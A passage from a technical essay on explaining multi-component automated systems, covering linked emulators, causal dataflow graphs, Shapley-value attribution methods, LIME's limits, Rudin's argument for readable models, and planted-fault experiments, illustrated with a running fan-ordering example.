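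Ming and Guillas automated this choice. Their procedure finds the component and the input that contribute most to the final variance, runs that component once at that input, refits its emulator, and repeats. They tried it on a chain of three artificial functions. Seven runs of the whole chain plus nine single-component runs chosen this way gave a lower error than ten runs of the whole chain, though both add up to 30 component runs. For longer chains, they link the first two layers, treat the result as a single emulator, link that to the third layer, and so on.

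Linking can improve accuracy considerably. Kyzyurova (2017) chained two wavy functions and ran the chain six times in *On Uncertainty Quantification for Systems of Computer Models*, the dissertation behind the 2018 paper. At 201 test points, the linked emulator had a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the composite emulator. The linked emulator's 95% intervals contained the true value at every point, while the composite emulator's wider intervals contained it at only 76% of points. Two fairly smooth functions in sequence can produce a much more wiggly one, which is hard to learn from six runs. Kyzyurova and colleagues found the composite emulator inferior in all their illustrations.

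Ming and Guillas got a more mixed result with a model of a fire-detection satellite, which has separate sub-models for orbit, attitude control and power supply. Linking helped to predict total power and the area of the solar panels when there were few runs, but the advantage soon disappeared beyond 20 runs. For total torque, linking was only marginally better. Most of the complexity was in the attitude-control model, and an analyst gains little by splitting up a chain when only one component is difficult.

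The satellite model also contains a loop, since attitude control and power each depend on the other. Linking works in only one direction, so a published method was first used to find and drop four weak connections that barely affected the final outputs. That would not work for the two Amazon sellers' pricing programs, because dropping either connection between them would remove the behaviour that needs explaining.

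The formulas also assume that the emulators in one layer make independent errors. If the analyst fitted the demand and delivery emulators to the same odd year, their errors might be related, and the variance for the order would then be wrong. Even when the assumption holds, the linked distribution isn't exactly normal. Ming and Guillas expect their approximation to get the distribution's mean and variance about right for a moderate number of layers, but not its full shape, so it isn't suited to estimating the chance of an extreme order.

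Good component emulators also don't guarantee a good linked emulator, as Kyzyurova showed with examples. An emulator of the stock rule might be accurate on average across delivery times from one to twenty weeks but inaccurate between seven and nine weeks, the range that contained the supply forecast that Monday. The analyst therefore has to test the linked emulator against runs of the whole system.

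### The dataflow graph as a causal graph

To link emulators, the analyst needs a dataflow graph, a map of which components send data to which. *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* (Paleyes, Guo, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) argues that this map can also serve as a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. In most systems, engineers have to reconstruct the map after the system is built, using monitoring tools that can miss connections. The paper recommends flow-based programming, a style from the 1970s in which each component declares its inputs and outputs and data travels only along declared connections. Developers then produce the full graph by building the system.

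The formal basis is a structural causal model, which describes each quantity $X_i$ as

$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i).$$

$PA_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents" in the graph), and $U_i$ is random noise. If the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per quantity:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid pa_i).$$

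Lawrence's scheme also breaks the system into conditional distributions, but it lets an analyst predict any quantity from any other. In the approach described here, each factor predicts a component's output from that component's own inputs, so an analyst can replace one factor and leave the others alone. Suppose the demand team has a new forecasting model and worries that later programs have adapted to the quirks of the old one. The analyst can run the new model on past data, substitute its forecasts for the old factor, and calculate the effect on orders. But if the new model produces forecasts that the ordering program has never received, the ordering program's factor may be wrong for them, because it also comes from past data.

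The buying system breaks the no-loops condition when the graph covers more than one week, because this week's order becomes next week's stock. The usual solution is to draw a separate copy of each quantity for each week.

The independence condition, which rules out hidden common causes, is harder to satisfy. Causes outside the software can connect two parts of the graph even when there is no arrow between them. A storm can keep shoppers at home and also delay lorries, affecting both forecasts through separate inputs. Two services can slow down together because they share a computer's memory. Paleyes and colleagues claim that flow-based programs need no assumption about hidden common causes, since the design guarantees that the graph has no hidden inputs, but this is right only about data moving inside the software. The paper's first example is a slow service whose trouble begins with a memory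 shortage elsewhere, and a graph of data alone would not show which services share a machine.

### Tracing a change backwards

The paper's algorithm starts from an output that has changed and works back through the graph. It compares an old period with a new one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the new distribution $p$ has moved from the old distribution $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

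The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If 10% of weekly orders exceeded 1,000 fans last year and 50% do this year, the divergence for that yes-or-no fact is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51$.

| Lines | Step | In the buying system |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Treat each data stream as a random variable, and each component as the distribution of its output given its inputs | The stock rule becomes $p(\text{order} \mid \text{forecasts, stock})$ |
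| 3–5 | Set up an empty table for components, an empty table for data streams, and an empty queue | – |
| 6–7 | Measure how much the target stream has changed, and put it in the queue | Compare this year's orders with last year's |
| 8–9 | While the queue has anything in it, take out the next stream | Take out the orders |
| 10 | Find the component that produces this stream | The stock rule |
| 11–12 | Compare how the component responded to its inputs in the two periods, and record the difference | Do the same forecasts and stock still lead to the same order? |
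| 13–14 | Score each of the component's inputs for its contribution to the change in the target | Score the demand forecast, the delivery forecast and the stock level |
| 15–17 | Add those inputs to the queue and go round again | Move back to the demand and supply models |
| 18–19 | Combine the scores along each path, if the scoring method needs it, and return both tables | – |

The algorithm keeps two tables because an output can change for two reasons. If the demand model still makes the same forecasts from the same sales history, its entry in the component table will be near zero, and the cause lies in the data, perhaps the school's purchase. If the same history now leads to higher forecasts, someone has changed or broken the model. (Line 15 adds streams to the queue without checking whether the algorithm has already examined them, so on a graph with a loop it would never stop.)

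This procedure can explain why orders are higher than last year, but not why the order on that Monday was for 8,200 fans, because a single order has no distribution to compare. It also treats the records within each period as independent, although stock levels carry over from week to week. Paleyes and colleagues tried it on a small insurance-claims program with planted faults and say it is unclear whether current causal methods will scale to the large graphs of real software.

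Line 14 doesn't specify how to score the inputs. One option is to divide the input's divergence by the output's divergence. The other is to use the Shapley value.

### Sharing out the Monday order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Let $v(S)$ be the result when only the players in the set $S$ take part. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it makes on joining. Since the credit depends on who joined earlier, the Shapley value averages over all $m!$ possible orders of the $m$ players:

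$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{P}\big[v(S_i^P \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^P)\big].$$

$S_i^P$ is the set of players before player $i$ in the order $P$. The credits always add up to the whole change, $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, a property called efficiency.

For the fans, the players are the demand and supply models. Until a model joins, we use its forecast from a normal week.

| Order of joining | Credit to the demand model | Credit to the supply model |
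|---|---|---|
| Demand, then supply | 2,200 − 400 = 1,800 | 8,200 − 2,200 = 6,000 |
| Supply, then demand | 8,200 − 2,800 = 5,400 | 2,800 − 400 = 2,400 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3,600 | 4,200 |

The two values add up to 7,800, the full increase over a normal week, because the method splits the joint effect, 3,600 fans, equally between the models.

The result depends on what the analyst compares the case with. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, computed Shapley values for a model's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of death. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex mattered a great deal. When they compared him with other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. For the fan order, a comparison with the previous November might give quite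 different numbers from a comparison with a normal week.

The other difficulty is computation. An exact calculation requires the result for every possible set of players, and twenty players form more than a million sets. Several methods avoid this by using what the analyst knows about the pipeline's structure.

### Passing credit back through a series of models

Chen and colleagues start at the last model and pass credit backwards, with a method called DeepSHAP. The query is how much each original input contributed to one particular output, relative to a chosen baseline, when the input reached that output through other models. Suppose the later models have given credit $\psi_k$ to an intermediate quantity $k$, which differs from its baseline by $\Delta_k$. If input $j$ is responsible for $\phi_{jk}$ of that difference, its credit is

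$$\psi_j = \sum_k \phi_{jk}\,\frac{\psi_k}{\Delta_k}.$$

This gives the conversion rates that the two teams' reports lacked. The demand forecast rose by 600 fans and accounts for 3,600 fans of the order, or six ordered for each fan added to the forecast. The school's purchase added 500 fans to the forecast, so it accounts for 3,000 of the order, and the warm autumn added 100, so it accounts for 600. The delivery forecast rose by six weeks and accounts for 4,200 fans, or 700 per week. The factory email added five of those weeks and accounts for 3,500 fans, and the port strike added one and accounts for 700. The four credits again add up to 7,800.

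In this example, the credits equal the exact Shapley values of the four original inputs, but that isn't true in general. Suppose the ordering program instead orders 6,000 fans if forecast demand reaches 950, and none otherwise. On its own, the school's purchase would raise the forecast from 400 to 900, and the warm autumn would raise it to 500, so neither would trigger the order. Because both are required, their exact Shapley values are 3,000 each. DeepSHAP would give 5,000 to the school and 1,000 to the weather, since it divides the credit by their contributions to the forecast. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee all the properties of exact Shapley values. They recommend it for debugging and finding leads, and suggest exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

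The method's practical advantage is that nobody has to share a model. A bank may base a loan decision partly on a credit score and a fraud score bought from other companies. The bank can calculate how much each score contributed and send those amounts to the companies, which divide them among their own inputs and send the results back. All three must use the same baseline cases. To test this, the researchers split a data set on home-equity credit into fraud, credit and bank features and trained a model on each part. Explaining the bank's model alone showed mainly that the two scores mattered. Dividing each score's contribution among its inputs revealed factors such as the time since the applicant's last missed payments, which an applicant would find far more meaningful than "your credit score".

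To check the attributions, the researchers masked the five inputs with the most positive or most negative credit and measured how much the prediction changed. DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods that need access to all three models, and was several orders of magnitude faster. This is good evidence that it finds influential inputs. But the pipeline was a simulation built from one data set, and its final model was weak, scoring 0.681 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

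In another test, Chen and colleagues added the model's error as a final step in the chain, so that the attributions would show which input had made a prediction wrong. They converted people's weights from kilograms to pounds in the last two cycles of their test data from a US health survey, but the model still treated the numbers as kilograms. Among people who had died, the attributions clearly showed that the inflated weights were causing errors. The fault was hard to see among survivors because the model treated high weight as protective, so the inflated weights only made its correct predictions more confident.

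### Rules on top of models

Many business systems end in a rule such as "if the customer is 45 or younger and the risk of losing them is at least 0.5, offer a 10% discount", where a model estimates the risk. *SMACE* (Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding which inputs to such a system stopped a case from meeting the rule, and how close each one was to its threshold.

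SMACE first rescales every quantity to run from 0 to 1. A condition that the case meets scores 1 minus the distance to the threshold, and a condition that it fails scores the distance minus 1. Scores near 1 or −1 therefore mean that the case is close to the threshold. If a condition concerns a model's output, SMACE divides the score among the model's inputs. The total for input $j$ is

$$e_j = r_j + \sum_m r_m\,\hat\phi_j^{(m)},$$

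where $r_j$ is the input's own score in the rule, $r_m$ is the score of model $m$, and $\hat\phi_j^{(m)}$ is the input's share of that model's attributions, ignoring their signs.

The paper compares SMACE with LIME and with SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values. In the simplest example, the rule has three conditions and no models, and the case fails the first two conditions.

| Condition | Value | SMACE | SHAP | LIME |
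|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 0.5$ | 0.6 | −0.90 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| $x_2 \ge 0.6$ | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| $x_3 \ge 0.2$ | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

SHAP and LIME give $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal scores, which Lopardo and colleagues regard as a failure. But equal credit is a sensible answer to the question of what caused the refusal, because the case has to meet both conditions and correcting only one would change nothing. SMACE gives $x_1$ the larger score because $x_1$ came closer to meeting its condition. Lopardo and colleagues required this ranking from the start, so producing it is no evidence that SMACE's explanation is better. The ranking may even mislead an applicant, since the condition they missed by a wide margin could be the real obstacle.

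In a second example, two models share an input. The rule requires $x_2 + 2x_3$ to be at least 1 and $700x_1 - 500x_2 + 1000x_3$ to be at most 600. For the same case, these come to 0.9 and 770, so the case fails both conditions. Raising $x_3$ would bring it closer to meeting the first condition but further from meeting the second. SMACE gives $x_3$ a single score of −0.54, which shows that $x_3$ is involved in the failure but not that raising it has opposite effects on the two conditions.

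The larger test used 100 refused cases from each of three data sets. Each method listed the inputs that counted against a case, and the researchers then varied those inputs at random to see how often the decision changed. SMACE did best on a cancer-treatment rule with 30 numerical inputs and one model. It matched SHAP on a fraud rule in which the model hardly mattered. The error bars of all three methods overlapped on a phone company's retention offers, which involved many non-numerical inputs.

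SMACE also requires each condition to compare one number with a fixed threshold, and each model to use only original inputs. Lopardo and colleagues call the second restriction very reasonable and say it holds in most real applications. But it excludes the bank that feeds a credit score into its own model and a driverless car whose cyclist detector relies on its road-surface detector. They suggest extending the method to such chains in future work.

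### Finding the harmful training records

The cause of a bad decision can also lie in a model's training data. Suppose the supply model learned from past emails that staff had labelled "late" or "on time", and some of the labels were wrong. The operator then wants to know which training records make the model less accurate. The players are now the records, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained only on the records in $S$. Even estimating the Shapley values from random samples requires training the model many times. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) reports that this often took an hour for only 1,000 records.

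DataScope replaces the pipeline's final model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the training records most similar to it. This surrogate needs no training. If it uses only the nearest record, a record affects a test case's predicted label only in sets of training records that contain no closer record, and a short formula gives the number of those sets.

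A small example has one test email, whose supplier really was late, and two training records. The record nearer to the email, A, is wrongly labeled "on time", and the other, B, is labeled "late". The classifier is right only when it has B without A, and it counts as wrong when it has no records. Adding A first changes nothing, and adding it after B turns a right answer into a wrong one, so A's Shapley value is −0.5, the average of 0 and −1. B's is +0.5. DataScope averages these values over all the test emails, and the records with the lowest averages are the first to check.

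Real pipelines also merge, filter and rescale their data before training, so DataScope tracks which original records produced each processed row. Some steps, such as subtracting an average, depend on every record at once, so DataScope reuses the average from the full data set. Karlaš and colleagues examined about 500,000 pipelines from Microsoft and found that the vast majority fit this scheme, either as written or after that approximation. They expect the surrogate to fail for models that depend on strong global properties of the data, and in those cases would go back to slow random sampling.

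The main tests of DataScope flipped each training label with a probability of 50%, repaired the labels in the order DataScope ranked them, and measured the final model's accuracy as the repairs progressed. This is the right test because it checks the surrogate's ranking on the model people would actually use. DataScope did at least as well as random sampling, and it was 100 to 1,000 times faster when the final model was a logistic regression and up to 10,000 times faster for boosted trees.

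The speed also made it possible to recompute the values after every repair. This mattered when the goal was a model that was fair to men and women as well as accurate. On census data, repairing labels for accuracy alone could make the model less fair. When fairness was the goal and the values were recomputed after each repair, accuracy rose significantly and fairness got worse only near the end.

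All these tasks had two labels, so flipping half the training labels at random made them no better than coin tosses. Any information about which ones were wrong had to come from a separate set of correctly labelled validation records. A company may not have such a set. If the same staff labelled both the training and validation emails and made the same mistakes in each, a mislabelled training record could raise the measured accuracy, and DataScope would rank it among the most helpful.

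## What can be argued and proved about an emulator's answers

DataScope can find mislabelled training records with a nearest-neighbour classifier, even if the model a company uses works in a completely different way. This is fine for ranking records, since an emulator only has to answer its query correctly. But because an emulator can do that without working like the system, its correct answers are weak evidence of how the system works inside.

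### The same outputs from different steps

One program adds two numbers and squares the sum, $(a+b)^2$, while another computes $a^2+2ab+b^2$. For $a=3$ and $b=4$, the first squares 7 and the second adds 9, 24 and 16, so both return 49. They agree for every other pair of numbers too, so an analyst cannot tell from any number of inputs and outputs which program produced them. An emulator with perfect fidelity to one program therefore has perfect fidelity to the other.

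This matters when something changes inside the system, but not if the operator only wants the output for $a=5$, which is 81 either way. If a fault halves the sum before the squaring step, the first program's output changes. The second program never computes that sum, so it can't have that fault. An emulator fitted to the fault-free system's inputs and outputs can't predict the effect of the fault, or even whether it is possible.

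The philosopher Andrés Páez accepts this limit in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. He uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the steps it takes to compute it. In his view, a simple surrogate can help people understand what the system computes but contains no information about the steps.

One remedy is to record the intermediate steps and treat each as a component. The buying system records its forecasts, so an analyst can change one and check whether the order changes as expected. But the same ambiguity exists within each component, and it is worst in neural networks, where nobody designed the intermediate steps and researchers have found competing mechanisms for the same behaviour.

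### When the records cannot settle a counterfactual

Suppose two programs forecast demand, and their forecasts $a$ and $b$ have been equal in every week on record. The stock rule uses a quantity that has always equaled both, so it could be $a$, $b$ or their average. All three fit the records perfectly, but if someone raises $a$ alone by 1, the quantity rises by 1, 0 or 0.5 respectively. Ten more years of records in which $a$ and $b$ are equal would not show which of the three the rule uses.

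The analyst can find out which formula is right with one deliberate run, by setting $a$ to 401 and $b$ to 400 and checking whether the output is 401, 400 or 400.5. LIME makes such runs automatically because it alters each input independently of the others. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the altered copies preserve none of the correlations in the original data. Like a sweep, these copies may therefore include situations that never occur.

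Outsiders often can't make such runs. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this inference. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that age and criminal history are themselves correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model might therefore give weight to race just to make up for a curve it can't represent. COMPAS may not use race at all beyond those correlations. (That would not make it fair, since a score can burden one group more heavily without using race as an input.)

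### Wrong parameters in a wrong model

Statisticians know a more general version of this problem from calibration, which means estimating a simulator's unknown parameters from measurements of the real world. The estimates can be wrong because the simulator itself is wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding a term for the simulator's own error. O'Hagan's slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) apply this to a simple machine that turns effort $x$ into work $z$:

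$$z_i = \beta x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency, $\delta(x)$ is the systematic error of the straight-line model, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise.

For example, a machine whose efficiency would be 0.65 without friction might do 0.60, 1.10 and 1.50 units of work at efforts of 1, 2 and 3. An analyst who ignores friction and fits a line through the origin would estimate its efficiency at 0.52. Repeating the measurements would make the analyst more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to 0.65.

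Including $\delta(x)$ removes the false confidence but doesn't identify the efficiency. An efficiency of 0.65 with errors of −0.05, −0.20 and −0.45 fits the data exactly, and so does an efficiency of 0.50 with errors of 0.10, 0.10 and 0. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge. For example, if friction can only reduce the work done, no error can be positive, so the efficiency is at least 0.60. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, found the same pattern in a full statistical analysis. Allowing for the model's error let them predict correctly within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter only when they also had realistic prior information about that error.

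A readable surrogate is usually a wrong model in this sense, with the automated system taking the place of the physical world. When an analyst fits a straight line to the stock rule, the slope absorbs whatever the line leaves out, as in the earlier fit across both delivery times. The line might still predict well enough for some purposes, but its slope can't be taken as a fact about the system.

### Predictions beyond the runs

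Suppose a system returned 0, 1 and 2 at inputs of 0, 1 and 2. The formulas $x$ and $x + x(x-1)(x-2)$ both fit these runs. At $x=3$ the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. They also differ between the tested inputs, though by less. At $x=1.5$ they give 1.5 and 1.125.

Any prediction at $x=3$ therefore rests on an assumption that the runs can't confirm. If the analyst knows that the output never changes by more than 2 per unit of input, the output at $x=3$ lies between 0 and 4, which rules out the second formula. At $x=10$ the same assumption only places the output between −14 and 18. The length scale of a Gaussian process is a similar but weaker assumption.

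Sometimes the assumption has good support. For example, anyone who has read the stock rule can calculate the order for a twenty-week delay, even if no such delay has ever happened. Someone without that knowledge can test the assumption by running the system in the new region. Researchers have measured failures outside the sampled region in software and AI agents.

### What an attribution leaves open

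Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using an attribution to infer which way to change an input can be no better than guessing. For example, if delivery time gets credit for thousands of fans in an order, quicker delivery would not necessarily make the order smaller.

Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over a set of baseline cases. For Shapley values, this property is called efficiency. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which scores each input by averaging the model's slope with respect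 to that input along a straight path from the baseline to the case, then multiplying by the change in the input.

In the fan order example, forecast demand is 1,000 and 800 fans are in stock. The baseline is a delivery time of two weeks and the case is eight weeks. Under the stock rule, the order rises from 2,200 to 8,200, by 1,000 fans for each extra week of delivery time. A different program could also order 2,200 fans at two weeks, but climb to 8,700 at seven weeks and then cut the order by 500 for each further week, since late fans would miss the summer. It would also order 8,200 at eight weeks.

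Only the delivery time differs from the baseline, so by completeness any such method must give it a score of 6,000 fans under both programs. But if a supplier offers to deliver one week sooner, the stock rule's order falls by 1,000 while the other program's order rises by 500. A reader can't tell from the score which will happen, because the score depends on the distance from the baseline and the question is about a small change near the case.

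Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist very generally. For any behaviour near the case and any score, a sufficiently rich family of models includes one that has both. An analyst who uses only the scores to tell, say, rising models from falling ones therefore faces the bound

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity and specificity here are the guaranteed success rates on the two kinds of model. Their sum can be at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves with one half each. The theorem requires inputs that vary continuously, some baseline cases outside the small region in question, and a family of models that can combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

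One objection is that this is a worst-case result, and trained models are not chosen to make an attribution method fail. Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers. One uses very simple curves such as $ax^2 - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, with a baseline whose inputs have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the attribution is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

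In one experiment, researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. To get the true answers, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the slope of the output with respect to each input, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

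I find the results on tables more persuasive than those on images.

 The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. Such a value can also mean that the rule helps in some combinations of rules and hurts equally in others.

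The theorem does not apply to several narrower queries. If the model is linear, the attributions reveal its behaviour. For a small enough change, the slope at the case gives the right answer. Attributions also still show how to divide the difference from the baseline among the inputs. This may be why DeepSHAP did well when Chen and colleagues masked whole inputs, which is a much larger change than a nudge.

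For other queries, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times, which they prove works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the order can't change by more than 1,000 fans per week of delivery time, and an analyst wants to know whether any extra delay of up to a week would change it by 200 fans. If one would, the order must differ from its original size over a range of delays at least 0.2 weeks long. A run at a random delay within the week therefore has at least a 20% chance of revealing a change, and eleven such runs have at least a 91% chance.

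The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs. At two minutes a run, the aircraft simulator would need almost four weeks. An analyst could use an emulator instead, but the guarantee would then apply to the emulator, not the aircraft. The guarantee also fails for business rules that jump at a threshold, because there is no limit on how fast their output changes.

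### What LIME's coefficients measure

These theorems don't apply to LIME because its coefficients don't have to add up to the difference from a baseline. But LIME has other difficulties. Garreau and von Luxburg asked whether it could correctly explain models so simple that a person already understands them. They reasoned that a method that fails on those models deserves little trust on a deep neural network.

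The slopes in the earlier fan example came from fitting a line directly to the inputs. LIME's standard program for tables adds a step. It divides each input's range into bins, usually four, and replaces each number with a yes-or-no fact: whether it falls in the same bin as the case to be explained. The coefficients belong to these facts. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for them, which becomes simple when the neighbourhood is very wide:

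$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid b_j = b_j^*] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\Big).$$

Here $p$ is the number of bins, $b_j$ is the bin of input $j$ in an altered copy, and $b_j^*$ is its bin in the original case. This simplifies to the average output inside the case's bin minus the average output across the other bins.

That difference can have the opposite sign to the slope. Suppose forecast demand is 400 fans, stock is 800, and the four bins are represented by delivery times of one, three, five and seven weeks. The stock rule then orders 0, 800, 1,600 and 2,400 fans respectively. For a case at five weeks, the coefficient is 1,600 minus the average of 0, 800 and 2,400, or about +533. For a case at three weeks, it is 800 minus the average of 0, 1,600 and 2,400, or about −533. Each extra week adds 400 fans in both cases, but an operator who read the second coefficient as a slope would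 conclude that longer delays reduce the order.

A surrogate can also give a coefficient of zero to an input that the model uses. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a slightly simplified LIME on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, in which the two inputs matter equally. The coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 when the neighbourhood's width was 1, but the second was zero when the width was 0.53. They also showed that, although the model is linear, LIME's surrogate usually gives the wrong output even for the case it is explaining.

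Both papers report reassuring results. With enough altered copies, the coefficients settle to fixed values, and inputs the model ignores get coefficients close to zero. A small change to the model changes the explanation only slightly. A small change to the case usually has no effect on the explanation, but one that crosses the edge of a bin can produce a completely different explanation.

For text, LIME deletes words instead of using bins, and the results are easier to read. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) found that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the model's weight for the word, multiplied by the word's TF-IDF value, a score that is high for words common in one document but rare in others. So if the supply model were a linear model of suppliers' emails, LIME would rank words like "closure" sensibly, but no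 such formula covers a language model that reads the whole email.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions should give up on surrogate explanations altogether. Her argument has these steps:

1. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model that copies most of its behaviour.
2. If the copy were perfect, nobody would need the original, because they could use the copy instead.
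3. So wherever people still need the original, the copy must sometimes be wrong.
4. People can't tell which explanations are wrong. If the copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody can trust it or the model it explains.
5. Even when the outputs agree, the copy may use different inputs, as ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have done.
6. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.
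7. People should therefore use readable models from the start.

Rudin's argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy. Her best example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped her team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

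Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such results. A finite data set usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She acknowledges that this is a conjecture, but it fits the examples.

The claim that a copy must be wrong holds only for a surrogate meant to cover everything the original does. An explanation can be accurate but too narrow to replace the system. For example, "When delivery takes two weeks, each extra fan of forecast demand adds three fans to the order" is exactly true of the stock rule, but it isn't enough to run a warehouse. Emulators built for one query at a time are closer to this kind of explanation.

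An explanation with a 10% error rate can still be useful. An operator with a well-tested emulator can see where its uncertainty is high and can rerun the real system before doing anything important. Someone refused bail can do neither, so Rudin's objection is much stronger for people subject to a decision than for engineers who maintain the system.

Readable models would also leave much of the problem with pipelines unsolved. Where a good readable component exists, Rudin's remedy removes the need for a surrogate of it. But people would still need a way to work out what the components do together, as the two Amazon sellers' simple pricing rules showed.

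### Can a false model give understanding?

Philosophers have mostly objected to the inference that if a surrogate is inaccurate, it can't help anyone understand. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the criticism of surrogates as an argument with three premises: surrogates compute a different function from the original model, they match its outputs imperfectly, and a surrogate with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third.

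Fleisher's main comparison is between LIME and the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real molecules are like that, but students who learn the law still learn something about gases. He argues that LIME's falsehoods help in the same ways. They make the model simple enough to follow. Setting some inputs to zero signals that those inputs make no important difference, and ignoring large changes directs attention to the small ones that a loan applicant might make.

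The comparison with the ideal gas law fits a surrogate's simplicity better than its zero coefficients. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example, LIME gave a coefficient of zero to an input that mattered exactly as much as the other one. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, whereas LIME's user usually gets no such warning. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree with one another and that some are not robust, so successful uses may be rare at present. He claims only that they are possible in principle, and his argument supports that.

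People can build systems so that surrogate explanations of them mislead rather than merely simplify. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) addresses this criticism, among others, in discussing how to separate useful idealisations from deceptive explanations.

Páez also defends simple surrogates, but he doesn't think they are idealisations like those in physics. Scientists can often bring an idealised model closer to the truth by adding detail. If someone added all the missing detail to a surrogate, it would become the opaque model it was supposed to explain. Since many different surrogates can fit a model equally well, they also can't all list its true causes.

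Páez instead argues that people understand a model if they can work out what it would do in other circumstances and use that to get what they need. A surrogate must therefore approximate the model reasonably well, and studies must show that its intended users can understand it. An advantage of this view is that researchers can test whether an explanation has worked, though they often don't. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included a user study.

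Whether an approximation is reasonable depends on its use. Páez suggests that patients could consult the decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a model of diabetes risk, and change their habits accordingly. The tree shows that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking affects whether the model classes someone as high risk. This may describe the model accurately, but Páez acknowledges that such a tree doesn't supply causal information about the world. A patient who follows it could change the model's classification without lowering their chance of getting diabetes.

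## Experiments with known faults in software and in AI agents

An explanation of a real failure is hard to check because usually nobody knows the right explanation. If a buying system ordered 8,200 fans by mistake, for example, the demand team and the supply team could each blame the other's forecast and produce figures to support it. Researchers avoid this problem by deliberately breaking one component of a working system. They then run an explanation method on the system's records, without including any information about what they changed, and check whether it identifies the broken component.

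The weakness of such a test is that somebody chose the fault. Planted faults may be bigger than natural ones, or leave traces that natural ones don't, so a method that does well on them may still do badly in ordinary use.

### A bug in an insurance program

In *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems*, Paleyes and Lawrence (2023) planted faults to test the tracing algorithm that works backwards through a dataflow graph and scores each data stream with Shapley values. Their main example is a program that processes car insurance claims. It separates high-value from low-value claims, sorts the low-value ones into simple and complex, and calculates a payout for each claim. They changed the sorting component so that it labelled every claim as simple, which shifted the payouts. They then collected the data from every stream before and after the change and ran the algorithm. These are the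 scores from one run.

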